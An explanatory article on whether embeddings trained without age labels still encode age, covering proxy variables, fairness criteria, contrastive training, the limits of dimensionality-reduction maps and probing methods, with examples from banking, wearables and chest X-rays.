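# Do embeddings learned without age labels encode age, and what does that mean for fairness audits?

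## What does it mean for an embedding to encode age when no one supplied ages?

Researchers at NICE Actimize, which makes software for detecting financial crime, trained a model on bank payment records without using anyone's age (Butvinik, Marcus and colleagues, *Temporal Contrastive Transformer for Financial Crime Detection*, 2026). When they plotted the model's output as a map of customers, age appeared to vary smoothly across it.

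An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model uses to represent a person, an image, a text or a record. Banks, insurers and advertisers increasingly base decisions about people on embeddings, and their developers often leave out age, sex and race in the hope of keeping those decisions fair. If the embeddings encode age anyway, leaving it out may not be enough. Whether this harms anyone depends on how the embeddings are later used.

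### Embeddings, encoders and heads

An online shopper's purchase history is a table of dates, prices and products. The table is longer for some customers than for others, and it is awkward to put directly into a statistical model. An encoder is a model that turns the table into an embedding, a fixed-length list of a few dozen to about a thousand numbers.

One simple kind of encoder gives every product a position and places each customer at the average position of the products they bought. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) use this method, among others, in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*. For example, if each position had only two numbers, nappies might be at (0.9, 0.1), reading glasses at (0.1, 0.9) and coffee at (0.5, 0.5). A customer who bought nappies and coffee would be at (0.7, 0.3), and one who bought reading glasses and coffee at (0.3, 0.7).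 Customers with similar baskets end up near one another. A reader can guess what the two numbers mean in this example, but that is often impossible in a real embedding. Blier-Wong (2026) notes in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, a review of how insurers use such models, that a single coordinate may have no meaning anyone can name, and that later models use the coordinates together.

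The encoder learns from data, usually without labels written by people. In self-supervised learning, the developer makes a training task out of the data itself, for instance by hiding one purchase in a history and adjusting the encoder until it predicts the missing item well. The financial company Revolut trained an encoder this way on 24 billion events from 26 million user records, masking random parts of the events for the model to reconstruct (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026, *PRAGMA*).

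After that, the developer can freeze the encoder and fit a much smaller model, called a head, on top of the embeddings. The head makes one particular prediction, such as whether a borrower will default, and it does need labels for that. This approach is attractive because the computationally heavy step, training the encoder, happens only once. Some developers also adjust a small fraction of the encoder's parameters for each task, and Revolut's researchers tried both ways.

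### Where embeddings go

Revolut's encoder serves six tasks, including credit scoring, fraud detection and product recommendation. This mix of serious and trivial uses is typical. *Query as Anchor* (2026) tests representations of users of Alipay, the Chinese payment service, on predicting fraud and money laundering, as well as who will be interested in takeaway food or a big sale.

Insurers can use embeddings in a pricing model instead of the usual rating variables or alongside them. Blier-Wong describes earlier work that turned street-view photographs of houces into embeddings and used them to improve predictions of sewer-backup and water-damage claims. In advertising, the standard way to find an audience is to start with example customers and look for people whose embeddings are close to theirs, which Kozaczuk and colleagues call lookalike modelling. This method doesn't need a prediction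 head because it selects people by the distance between embeddings. Recruitment software compares embeddings of CVs with embeddings of job descriptions, and medical researchers build diagnostic models on embeddings of X-rays and tissue slides.

The people who train an encoder may not know what others will build on it. *Encode Me If You Can* (2025) describes a recommender-systems contest, the RecSys Challenge 2025, that tested for this situation. Small neural networks used each entrant's representations of shoppers to predict whether a shopper would leave and what they would buy. The organisers revealed three further tasks, including one about the prices a shopper would choose, only after the competition had ended. A developer in that position can examine the embedding but not yet the decisions others will make with it.

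### Why leaving age out is not enough

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as age, sex or race, on which the law or a fairness standard restricts unequal treatment. The simplest precaution is to delete the attribute from a model's inputs, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. This prevents a rule from explicitly testing for age and giving older people worse terms, but it doesn't remove proxies, which are permitted inputs, or combinations of inputs, that carry information about a protected attribute.

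Ordinary purchases contain many clues to age. In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) collected the Amazon histories of 4,248 US customers, reduced each one to the product categories the customer had ever bought, and trained simple models to predict what customers had reported about themselves. The model for people aged 55 and older reached an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.87. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Buying corrective eyeglasses counted towards a prediction that the customer was in the oldest group, while buying tampons counted against it.

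No single product revealed age, however. Berke and colleagues estimated that buying a container for used needles raised the odds of diabetes in the household more than sevenfold, whereas many product categories each revealed a little about age. Removing eyeglasses from the record would therefore not hide much. The study used raw purchase categories and trained on known ages, so its result applies to an encoder's inputs, not the embeddings it produces. Still, a developer who deletes the birth date leaves a good deal of information about age in those inputs.

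In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) rejected unawareness, which they call "fairness through blindness", because of redundant encodings, in which a test for group membership can be replaced by another test that is equivalent in practice. They argue that deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile would almost surely not hide a man's homosexuality, because an informal study had already predicted it from the preferences of his male friends. After months or years of online activity, group membership may be "embedded holographically in the history", spread across the whole record rather than contained in any one entry. Such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody intends it or knows about it.

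They also raise a less often repeated objection, that ignoring group membership can lead to mistakes. Suppose one community steers its most talented students into engineering and another steers them into finance. A recruiter who ignores community and looks for a finance background will pick the wrong candidates from the first community.

### Two standards for decisions

If the inputs offer no guarantee, an alternative is to check the results. Two criteria come up constantly, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give standard definitions of both. Write A for a person's group, Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the prediction or decision. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group:

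Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = young) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = old)

Equal error rates, which Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds, require the rates to match among people with the same true outcome:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = young, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = old, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants under 35 and 1,000 aged 55 or over. If given a loan, 600 of the younger applicants and 800 of the older ones would repay it. The lender is considering two rules.

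| | Rule A, under 35 | Rule A, 55 and over | Rule B, under 35 | Rule B, 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, among those who would repay | 540 of 600 (90%) | 720 of 800 (90%) | 570 of 600 (95%) | 680 of 800 (85%) |
| Approved, among those who would default | 80 of 400 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Approved in all | 620 (62%) | 760 (76%) | 700 (70%) | 700 (70%) |

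Rule A has equal error rates because, in both age groups, it rejects 10% of applicants who would repay and approves 20% of those who would default. But it violates demographic parity, approving 76% of older applicants and only 62% of younger ones. Rule B satisfies parity by approving 70% of each group, but among applicants who would repay, it rejects 15% of the older ones and only 5% of the younger ones.

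Hardt and colleagues object to parity because it rules out even perfect prediction when groups repay at different rates. If 60% of the younger group and 80% of the older group would repay, a lender who knew exactly who they were would approve those percentages and fail the test. Dwork and colleagues add that a firm can meet parity in bad faith by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Equal error rates avoid both problems but depend on the quality of Y, the recorded outcome. If past unfairness affected who defaulted, the criterion still counts that record as correct, and in practice a lender rarely learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Equal opportunity is a milder version that requires equal treatment only among those who would repay.

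Both criteria depend on Ŷ, and an embedding has no Ŷ, so there are no approvals or refusals to count by age group. In *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) write that most fairness criteria presuppose a supervised task with outcome labels, while people widely assume that representations learned without labels are neutral. Demographic parity does not need true outcomes, only decisions, but an embedding alone supplies neither.

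### Encoding, use and disparity

The claim that this embedding contains age is therefore different from the claim that this system is unfair to older people, and a third claim lies between them.

An embedding encodes age if a model can predict age from it better than chance. The usual test is to train a probe, a simple model fitted to predict known ages from a frozen encoder's embeddings. A head uses age if removing the age signal from the embedding changes the head's predictions. A disparity is a difference between age groups in outcomes or error rates, such as the one each rule in the table produces.

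An embedding can encode age even when the model built on it does not use age and its decisions do not differ by age. Suppose a grocer's encoder gives each customer two numbers. The first rises with age because it reflects a taste for certain products. The second reflects how often the customer shops at weekends and is distributed the same way at every age. A probe can easily predict age from the first number. The grocer then builds a head that offers a Saturday delivery slot to every customer whose second number exceeds 0.5. Replacing the first number with its average for every customer removes the age signal but changes no offers, so the head does not use age. Equal shares of older and younger customers receive the offer, and if the second number predicts the wish for a Saturday slot equally well at all ages, the error rates match too.

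A head can use age and still offer slots to equal shares of both groups. For example, if older customers shop less at weekends and the head gives extra weight to the first number, the two effects might cancel. Disparity can also arise when the embedding doesn't encode age. If an embedding's numbers have the same distribution at every age, any head that takes no other input will satisfy demographic parity, but its error rates may still differ between age groups. Rule B could use such an embedding if the same numbers went with a higher chance of repayment among older applicants than among younger ones.

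Each claim also requires different evidence. To show that embeddings encode age, a researcher needs the embeddings and some known ages. Showing use requires access to the head, and showing disparity requires the head's decisions, plus true outcomes if the question is about errors. A map like the one of bank customers is evidence only about encoding.

### How age differs from sex and race

Most writing on algorithmic fairness uses a binary attribute as its example, but age is continuous. The definition of equalized odds covers continuous attributes, as Hardt and colleagues point out, but a table of rates needs age bands, and the choice of bands affects what it shows. If a lender favoured applicants aged 20 over those aged 30, an "under 35" band would hide it. The bands also affect measures of encoding. In the Amazon data, AUC was 0.81 for ages 18 to 34 and 0.87 for 55 and older, but only 0.71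 for the band between them, probably because that band has neighbours on both sides and people on either side of a boundary shop much alike. An embedding can also arrange people by age without sorting them into groups. This is called an age gradient, a gradual change in age along some direction or path in the embedding space.

A customer's embedding shifts as new purchases enter the history, and some of that shift reflects ageing. Because everyone ages, the ethics of treating people differently by age are also more complicated. An insurer that charges all 20-year-old drivers a higher premium treats people alike over their whole lives, provided that the rule lasts, whereas an insurer that charges one sex more does not. But a worker whom employers reject at 58 has no later chance to benefit from being young, and rules seldom stay fixed long enough for successive generations to be treated the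 same.

Finally, age is often a legitimate factor. The risk of heart disease and of most cancers rises with age, and doctors lower the doses of some drugs for older patients because kidney function declines. A model of fracture risk with no information about age would probably be worse and might be dangerous. Life insurers also set premiums by age. The law permits some distinctions by age that it would not permit by race, on terms that vary between countries and between credit, employment and insurance. An age signal that is useful in a clinic may therefore be objectionable when the same embedding is used to shortlist job applicants.

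## Why does age appear in embeddings trained without it?

Sleep patterns, pulse recordings and survey answers, like purchases, contain many small traces of age. Age ends up in the embedding only if these traces add up to a substantial signal and the training task rewards the encoder for keeping that signal while discarding other detail.

### How weak clues add up

Suppose a record has k inputs, each of which has correlation r with age. Put age and every input on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, flip signs where necessary so that all the correlations are positive, and write

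xᵢ = r·a + √(1 − r²)·eᵢ

where a is age and eᵢ is everything else that affects input i. Assume that the eᵢ have variance 1 and are independent of age and of one another, so that age is the only thing the inputs share. Since the inputs are then interchangeable, the best linear combination gives them equal weight, and it is enough to add them up:

S = k·r·a + √(1 − r²)·(e₁ + … + eₖ)

The age part of this sum has variance k²r², because the same age is in it k times. The other part has variance of only k(1 − r²), because independent errors partly cancel. R², the share of the variance in age that S accounts for, equals the age part's share of the total:

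R² = k²r² / (k²r² + k(1 − r²)) = k r² / (1 + (k − 1) r²)

An input that has a correlation of 0.2 with age accounts for 4% of the variance in age, so it is nearly useless by itself. Twenty-five such inputs together account for about 51%, and their sum has a correlation of 0.71 with age.

Real inputs usually do worse than this because they share more than age. A customer who buys a lawnmower probably also buys compost, and the compost adds little to what the lawnmower already revealed about age. If the eᵢ correlate with one another at c, they cancel less completely, and the formula becomes

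R² = k r² / (k r² + (1 − r²)(1 + (k − 1)c))

Adding more inputs then helps only up to a limit of r² / (r² + (1 − r²)c), which is 0.17 when r and c are both 0.2.

| Number of inputs, each with r = 0.2 | R² if they share only age | R² if the rest also correlates at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

Data that Bingham and colleagues analysed show how large the shortfall can be. Among 22 questions on ethics and morals from the Canadian part of the World Values Survey, the strongest correlation between any one answer and age was 0.35. The best combination they found with a standard linear method reached 0.41, an R² of 0.17. In US census data, they first removed every column whose correlation with age exceeded 0.3. The strongest of the remaining 25 columns had a correlation of 0.27, and the best combination reached only 0.28.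 That is an R² of 0.08, where the ideal formula suggests 0.51. The difference is partly because the columns overlap and partly, no doubt, because most of them correlated with age at much less than 0.2.

The formula also omits nonlinear relationships. People in their thirties buy more nappies than people aged 20 or 70, so nappy purchases might have almost no correlation with age across a whole population and still be informative about it. A neural network can use such a pattern, but it cannot extract more information about age than its inputs contain.

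### What reconstruction and prediction keep

An embedding is usually much shorter than the record it represents, so the encoder has to discard some information. The oldest way to choose what to keep is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. The analyst keeps the first K of these directions.

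In the idealised case above, the first component of PCA keeps all the linear information about age. The equal-weights direction, which best predicts age, has a variance of 1.96, and every direction at right angles to it has a variance of 0.96, so PCA ranks it first. This component is one number out of 25 and carries less than 8% of the total variance. It comes first because age is the only thing the inputs have in common. If income affected the same purchases more strongly than age did, the income direction would come first.

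Bingham and colleagues give a formula for the general case. Let λᵢ be the variance of component i, γᵢ the weight that age has along it, and σ² the variance of age. Then

R² kept = Σ γᵢ²λᵢ / σ², summed over the first K components

and the same sum over the remaining components is the R² lost. Each term is the squared correlation between one component and age. Suppose three components have variances of 10, 3 and 1, and squared correlations with age of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.20. Keeping two of them preserves 93% of the variance in the data but only 0.12 of the available 0.32 in R². PCA ranks components by variance, and that ranking need not have anything to do with age.

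An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. It favors the largest features in the data, because getting those right reduces its error most. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025), a theoretical comparison of training methods, finds that reconstruction works well when the important features are also the largest and poorly when strong irrelevant noise hides them. Whether an autoencoder's embedding encodes age therefore depends on how much of the raw signal age accounts for.

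Age accounted for little of the variance in the embeddings that Spathis, Perez-Pozuelo and colleagues (2020) studied in *Learning Generalizable Physiological Representations from Large-scale Wearable Data*. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct movement recordings and a second network to predict from movement what the wearer's heart rate would be 15 seconds later. They then compressed the embeddings to varying degrees with PCA and tested whether a linear model could tell the older half of about 1,500 adults from the younger half. When they kept 90% of the variance, the autoencoder's embeddings gave an AUC of 0.46, no better than guessing. At 99.9% it rose to 0.60. The heart-rate network went from 0.55 to 0.67 over the same range, while the autoencoder's score for energy expenditure barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.72. Information about age evidently lay in directions of small variance,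 which heavy compression removed. The heart-rate network did better at every level of compression, probably because the heart's response to effort depends on age more than movement itself does.

The other common kind of task is to predict a hidden part of a record, as Revolut's encoder did in training, or the next event. This favours encoding age. Suppose a 26th weak clue of the same kind is hidden. The other 25 can help to predict it only through age, so the best linear prediction is r times the best estimate of age, which accounts for r² × R² = 0.04 × 0.51, or about 2% of the hidden input's variance. The gain is tiny, but the same estimate helps to predict any input the developer hides, so an encoder that devotes one coordinate to age gets the gain each time. In real records, income, region and household size offer similar gains and compete with age for space in the embedding.

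Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*, tested this kind of training on recordings from 10,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They hid five-minute stretches of a person's day and trained the encoder to pick the true stretch from alternatives taken from the same day. A linear probe then predicted age with an R² of 0.49. Recognising the person could not have helped the encoder choose, because all the alternatives came from that person. Age must have been useful in some other way, perhaps because older and younger people's days unfold differently.

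### How contrastive learning rewards stable traits

Contrastive learning dispenses with rebuilding the data. The developer specifies which items match, and training pulls the embeddings of matching items together and pushes those of other items apart. The usual loss, InfoNCE, comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. In the form now common, the loss for one item with embedding z is

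L = −log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(z, zⱼ)/τ) ]

Here z⁺ is the embedding of the matching item, the sum runs over all N candidates including the match, sim measures how similar two embeddings are, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes non-matching items with similar embeddings from those with dissimilar ones. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct match among the N candidates. Van den Oord and colleagues show that log N − L is a lower bound on the mutual information between the matching items, which measures how much either one reveals about the other. Reducing the loss therefore pushes the encoder to capture whatever the two items have in common.

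Suppose the two items are recordings of the same person, and the other 999 candidates are recordings of other people. An encoder that guesses at random has a loss of log 1,000, or 6.91. If it could recognise only which of five equally common age bands a recording came from, it would narrow the choice to about 200 candidates and reduce the loss by 1.61, to 5.30. Recognising only sex would reduce it by 0.69. Recognising mood or the day's weather would help little, because these often differ between two recordings of one person.

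Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) prove a theorem that formalises this intuition in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They divide the hidden causes of the data into content, which is identical in both members of a matching pair, and style, which may change. Under idealised conditions, contrastive training recovers all of the content and none of the style. The developer determines what counts as content by choosing the pairs. If each pair consists of two recordings of the same person made weeks apart, the person's birth year is content, and their age is too for practical purposes. The theorem guarantees recovery only up to an invertible mapping, so age will be present but may be encoded nonlinearly, in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly.

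The loss rewards an encoder for telling people apart, and the features that distinguish them, such as the shape of a pulse wave or a habit of paying by cheque, often vary with age. An encoder that could recognise every individual by some arbitrary quirk would not reduce the loss further by also encoding age.

Speech embeddings learned without labels can encode a stable trait such as the speaker's identity. Van den Oord and colleagues trained an encoder to pick which of several snippets of sound came next, at most an eighth of a second ahead. A linear classifier could then use the embeddings to identify the speaker, out of 251, with 97.4% accuracy, compared with 1.9% for an untrained encoder. When the wrong snippets came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, the embeddings gave 57.3% accuracy in identifying speech sounds. When they came from other recordings by the same speaker,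 accuracy rose to 64.6%, presumably because the encoder could no longer find the right snippet by matching the voice and had to use what the person was saying.

Butvinik and colleagues found the same shortcut in bank payments. In early experiments they gave their encoder fixed attributes as well as transactions, and it learned to pick out the matching sequence from those attributes without learning much about behaviour over time. They therefore trained on transactions alone. That removes the explicit shortcut, but the transactions still reflect lasting habits. Since the wrong answers came from other sequences in the same training batch, any habit that distinguishes one customer from others still helps the encoder pick the right match.

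### Pairing recordings of the same person

Developers of contrastive encoders can make matching pairs by distorting one recording in two ways or by taking two separate recordings from one person. The clearest comparison comes from Apple. In *Large-Scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals*, Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues (2023) trained encoders on Apple Watch data from 141,207 participants with optical pulse recordings and 106,643 with electrocardiograms (ECGs). They tried both kinds of pair for each encoder and used linear probes to predict what participants had reported about themselves.

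| | Pulse, same-person pairs | Pulse, same-recording pairs | ECG, same-person pairs | ECG, same-recording pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in age (years) | 3.19 | 6.60 | 6.33 | 9.01 |
| AUC, over 50 or not | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.783 |
| AUC, sex | 0.993 | 0.870 | 0.951 | 0.854 |
| AUC, body mass index over 30 or not | 0.918 | 0.766 | 0.797 | 0.734 |

Same-person pairs cut the error in predicted age by about half for pulse recordings and by 30% for ECGs. They also made sex and body mass index easier to predict, as expected if they favour stable traits in general. Embeddings trained on same-recording pairs encode age as well, with an AUC of 0.900 for pulse recordings. Two distorted copies of a recording come from a person of one age, so age is content in both designs. The copies also share that minute's heart rate, posture and sensor noise, which may be enough to match them.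 Most of those passing details differ between two separate recordings, so the encoder has to rely on traits of the person.

Bank data support the same conclusion. In *Event sequence metric learning*, Babaev, Kireev and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder to match different slices of the same customer's card transactions and compared it with one trained to predict future events, using the method of van den Oord and colleagues. A classifier sorted customers into four age groups with 63.9% accuracy from the first encoder's embeddings and 59.5% from the second's. Accuracy was also higher when the non-matches used in training were the customers whose embeddings were most easily confused with the original customer's (63.7%) than when they were chosen at random (61.5%).

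Recent models still train on pairs of recordings from the same person. *WavesFM* (2026), a model for wearable sensors, matches separate segments from the same person to avoid heavy artificial distortion, and *BCG-FM* (2026), a model for bed sensors from the sleep-technology company Eight Sleep, matches different nights up to 90 days apart. But same-person pairs do not always make much difference. When Wang and colleagues added pairs of days from the same wearer to their masked training, the R² for age rose only from 0.493 to 0.512, or to 0.514 if they introduced the pairs later in training. Those gains are about the size of the variation between test folds. Doubling the size of the encoder raised R² more, to 0.554. This test of same-person pairs was weaker than Apple's, because the pairs contributed only a tenth of the training loss and supplemented a task that already captured age well.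 Wang and colleagues suggest that a week of recording per person may also have been too little.

*Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (Mahmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the time between the two recordings also matters. The study used home sensors that had followed people for up to 2.7 years, and measured how much an embedding revealed about the coming days beyond what was typical of that person. Increasing the maximum gap between matched recordings from 2 to 128 days reduced this information by 83% for people living alone and 89% for shared households. Another experiment kept the pairs close together but lengthened the record from 30 days to its full span. Information about changing behaviour fell by a third among people living alone, while it became easier to identify the person from the embedding.

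Mahmood and colleagues measured identity rather than age, but age should behave in much the same way over these periods. A person ages only four months in 128 days, while participants differ in age by decades. A wide gap between recordings therefore removes competing information and leaves age almost untouched. Using the same person's other records as non-matches restored the lost information about behaviour, but identity remained easy to read, so this remedy probably doesn't remove age either. Age stops being useful only if all the non-matches are as old as the person. Wang and colleagues tried something close to this in early experiments, filling each training batch with people of similar age, sex and body mass index. They noticed no improvement in performance, but that doesn't show whether age became harder to read.

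### Why age forms a gradient

On average, 40-year-olds differ very little from 41-year-olds in their habits and bodies. Neural encoders generally give similar embeddings to similar inputs, so the average embedding moves only slightly from one year of age to the next. These averages form a continuous path from the youngest people to the oldest. Most datasets record sex as one of two values, so the average embeddings for sex are two separate points.

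Those points look like clusters only if the evidence is strong enough. Suppose each of the 25 weak clues has a correlation of 0.2 with sex, and there are equal numbers of men and women. Along the best direction, the centres of the two groups are then 2.04 within-group standard deviations apart. Two equal bell curves begin to show separate peaks at a distance of 2, so the groups would look like a single cloud with a faint dent. With 100 such clues, the distance is 4.1 and there are two obvious clusters. For age, more clues make the path narrower but don't break it up. If ages in the population have a standard deviation of 15 years, 25 clues predict a person's age with a typical error of 10.5 years, and 100 clues with an error of 6.6 years. A clear gradient in the averages can therefore exist even when near neighbours differ in age by a decade or more.

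Identity is a categorical attribute with many values, and it produces clusters. When Abbaspourazad and colleagues plotted 20 recordings from each of ten people, the recordings grouped by person. Babaev and colleagues also report four clusters on a map of bank customers coloured by age group, some on opposite sides of the cloud and others in the middle. But their data divided age into four bands, and a continuous arrangement of ages would look much the same if it were coloured in four bands.

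Age does not always form a gradient in an embedding. Many habits change at once when people leave school or retire, so a dataset dominated by such changes could have clusters of people separated by gaps. A sample of students and care-home residents would have two clusters because it contains nobody in between. The path through the embedding as age increases can also bend back on itself. If students and pensioners both shop on weekday mornings, an encoder that relies on shopping times will put them close together, and no straight direction will run from young to old.

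Age may also affect people differently. If men's and women's purchases change in unrelated directions as they get older, the embedding will contain a separate age path for each. Bingham and colleagues look for age orderings with a self-organising map, a grid-shaped model that places similar records near one another. They note that this placement guarantees only that age changes slowly from each point to the next. A single ordering from young to old emerges if age follows one underlying dimension of the data, but if age depends on several independent dimensions, it may rise in different directions in different parts of the map.

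## How can age in an embedding be seen and measured?

People can't see an age gradient by reading the 32 or 768 numbers in each person's embedding, so researchers often reduce the embeddings to a two-dimensional map with one dot per person, coloured or sized by age. A map is quick to make and may reveal a pattern that nobody thought to test for. But reducing the embeddings to two dimensions loses information, and each mapping method distorts them differently.

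### What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP preserve

A PCA map plots the first two principal components. It is a linear projection, so its axes have a definite meaning and it never makes two people look further apart than they are. But it shows nothing outside those two directions, so dots that overlap on the map may be far apart along other components. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of mapping methods, includes a PCA map of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into embeddings of 768 numbers. The map's two axes carried only 6.6% of the variance.

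The method known as t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) does not try to preserve all distances, only to keep neighbours together. For each person i, it converts the distances d to everyone else into weights that add up to 1:

p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²), summed over everyone except i

The constant σᵢ sets how far person i's neighbourhood reaches. The algorithm adjusts it so that everyone has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user chooses. The algorithm then moves the dots on the map until weights calculated in a similar way from their positions match the original weights as closely as possible.

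Adding the same amount C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose the distance between two people is 1 if they are in the same group and 3 if they are not. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76, which makes the groups barely distinguishable, yet t-SNE produces the same map. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that any clustered t-SNE map could have come from data with almost no separation. They also built an impostor of a real dataset of 2,638 cells, with much weaker clusters but a practically identical map. The impostor kept the order of each cell's neighbours and changed only how much nearer some were than others. A t-SNE map might therefore make a weak tendency for people to resemble others of their own age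 look strong.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) also works from neighbours, but pulls them together more strongly, which makes clusters tighter. Its formula subtracts the distance to a person's nearest neighbour from all that person's other distances, so adding a constant to every distance makes no difference here either. *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, lists several weaknesses. The axes have no specific meaning, short distances take priority over long ones, and the algorithm can find structure in noise, especially in small, noisy samples.

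Better software will not remove these distortions altogether. In 32 dimensions, 33 people can all be equally far from one another, but only three can on a flat page. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that in many cases no map with a fixed number of dimensions can keep all neighbours close and everyone else further away.

Maps can also hide a gradient. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 20,300 cells from laboratory-grown brain tissue aged 0 to 120 days. Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that follows chains of neighbours through the data, ordered the cells by development along its first axis. UMAP and especially t-SNE broke them into separate clusters, which hid the continuous progression. In genetic data, these two methods may put a child whose parents come from different continents inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. They could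 do the same to middle-aged people whose embeddings lie between those of the young and the old. De Bodt and colleagues recommend using maps to suggest hypotheses, testing these by other means, and not using the two map coordinates in further calculations.

### The map of bank customers

Butvinik and colleagues mapped bank customers using UMAP. In the caption, they describe "smooth age-related structure", in which customers of similar ages form coherent regions with gradual transitions between them.

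The data are real wire transfers and other electronic payments made over several years. Training required at least 15 past transactions followed by at least three more. The encoder compressed each sequence into 32 numbers. It was trained contrastively in batches of 256, with each sequence matched to the same customer's next stretch of activity. Its inputs included no fixed attributes, so presumably no birth date. The map shows customers from the validation set, with marker size representing "customer age".

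The paper gives no number to support the description. It reports no probe for age, no correlation between customers' ages and those of their neighbours, and no comparison with shuffled ages. Its analysis of the embedding space compares fraudulent with legitimate activity and then discusses the map. Its main results also concern fraud. A classifier using only the embeddings reached an AUC of 0.864, compared with 0.925 for one using 30 hand-made features.

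It is also unclear whose age the map shows. Butvinik and colleagues write that the transactions are "associated with business entities", and they never define customer age. If the customers are companies, it could be the time since a company was founded, the time since it opened its account, or the age of an owner. A company's age is not a protected attribute. It would be unsurprising for an embedding of payments to encode account age, because new customers have short histories and the inputs included transaction counts. The map is relevant to age discrimination only if the markers represent people's ages.

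The way the map is drawn can also mislead. Large markers cover small ones, so a region that mixes old and young customers can look uniformly old. De Bodt and colleagues recommend small, transparent markers plotted in random order. They also mention a user study in which novices preferred maps with gradual structure, so an impression of smoothness may partly reflect the viewer's preference.

A simple calculation would test whether the age gradient exists in the full 32-number embedding or is a product of UMAP. It would correlate each customer's age with the average age of their 15 nearest neighbours in that embedding, then repeat this with the ages shuffled among customers. If the real correlation is well above the shuffled ones, the gradient exists in the embedding.

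### Chest X-rays whose maps show nothing

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, found the opposite. They studied six models trained to match medical images with text such as radiologists' reports, using 8,950 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public hospital collection. They coloured PCA maps by age, sex and race and saw no clear pattern. They then trained three kinds of probe on the image embeddings: a linear probe, a k-nearest-neighbours probe that predicts from the most similar images, and a small neural network. The table gives their AUCs for age and sex.

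| Model | Age, linear | Age, neighbours | Age, network | Sex, linear | Sex, neighbours | Sex, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Biovil | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Biovil-t | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| CheXzero | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
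| CXR-CLIP | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The published maps show embeddings from MedImageInsight, from which a linear probe could predict sex almost perfectly. If a probe's scores form bell curves of equal width in two groups, the distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. An AUC of 0.98 gives a distance of 2.9, enough for two visible clouds if the map shows the right direction. The PCA maps evidently show other directions. An AUC of 0.87 gives a distance of only 1.6, and two age groups that close would look like a single cloud from any angle, because separate peaks appear only when the distance exceeds 2.

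The maps included embeddings of both images and reports. The two kinds lie far apart, and that gap probably took up much of one axis. Sourget and colleagues also compared the average embedding of patients aged 18 to 25 with that of patients over 80. The difference was small and spread over many coordinates, none of which stood out.

The nearest-neighbours probe gave the worst result for age in all six models. On CXR-CLIP's embeddings it scored 0.58, compared with 0.84 for the linear probe. Age is therefore encoded along a direction in that embedding but has little influence on which images are close together. Since t-SNE and UMAP build their maps from nearest neighbours, those maps would probably show little of the age information.

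The choice of probe matters even more for sex. On MedCLIP, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.59 and the neural network reached 0.94. An auditor who tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the embedding contained almost nothing about sex.

### Probes and their scores

A linear probe for age is usually an ordinary regression,

â = w·z + b

where z is the embedding, â is the predicted age, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b to make the squared errors small. Analysts often add a penalty on large weights. A linear probe shows whether a simple head could read age with little effort. A nonlinear probe can also find age in a less accessible form, but it needs more data and can more easily memorise its training examples.

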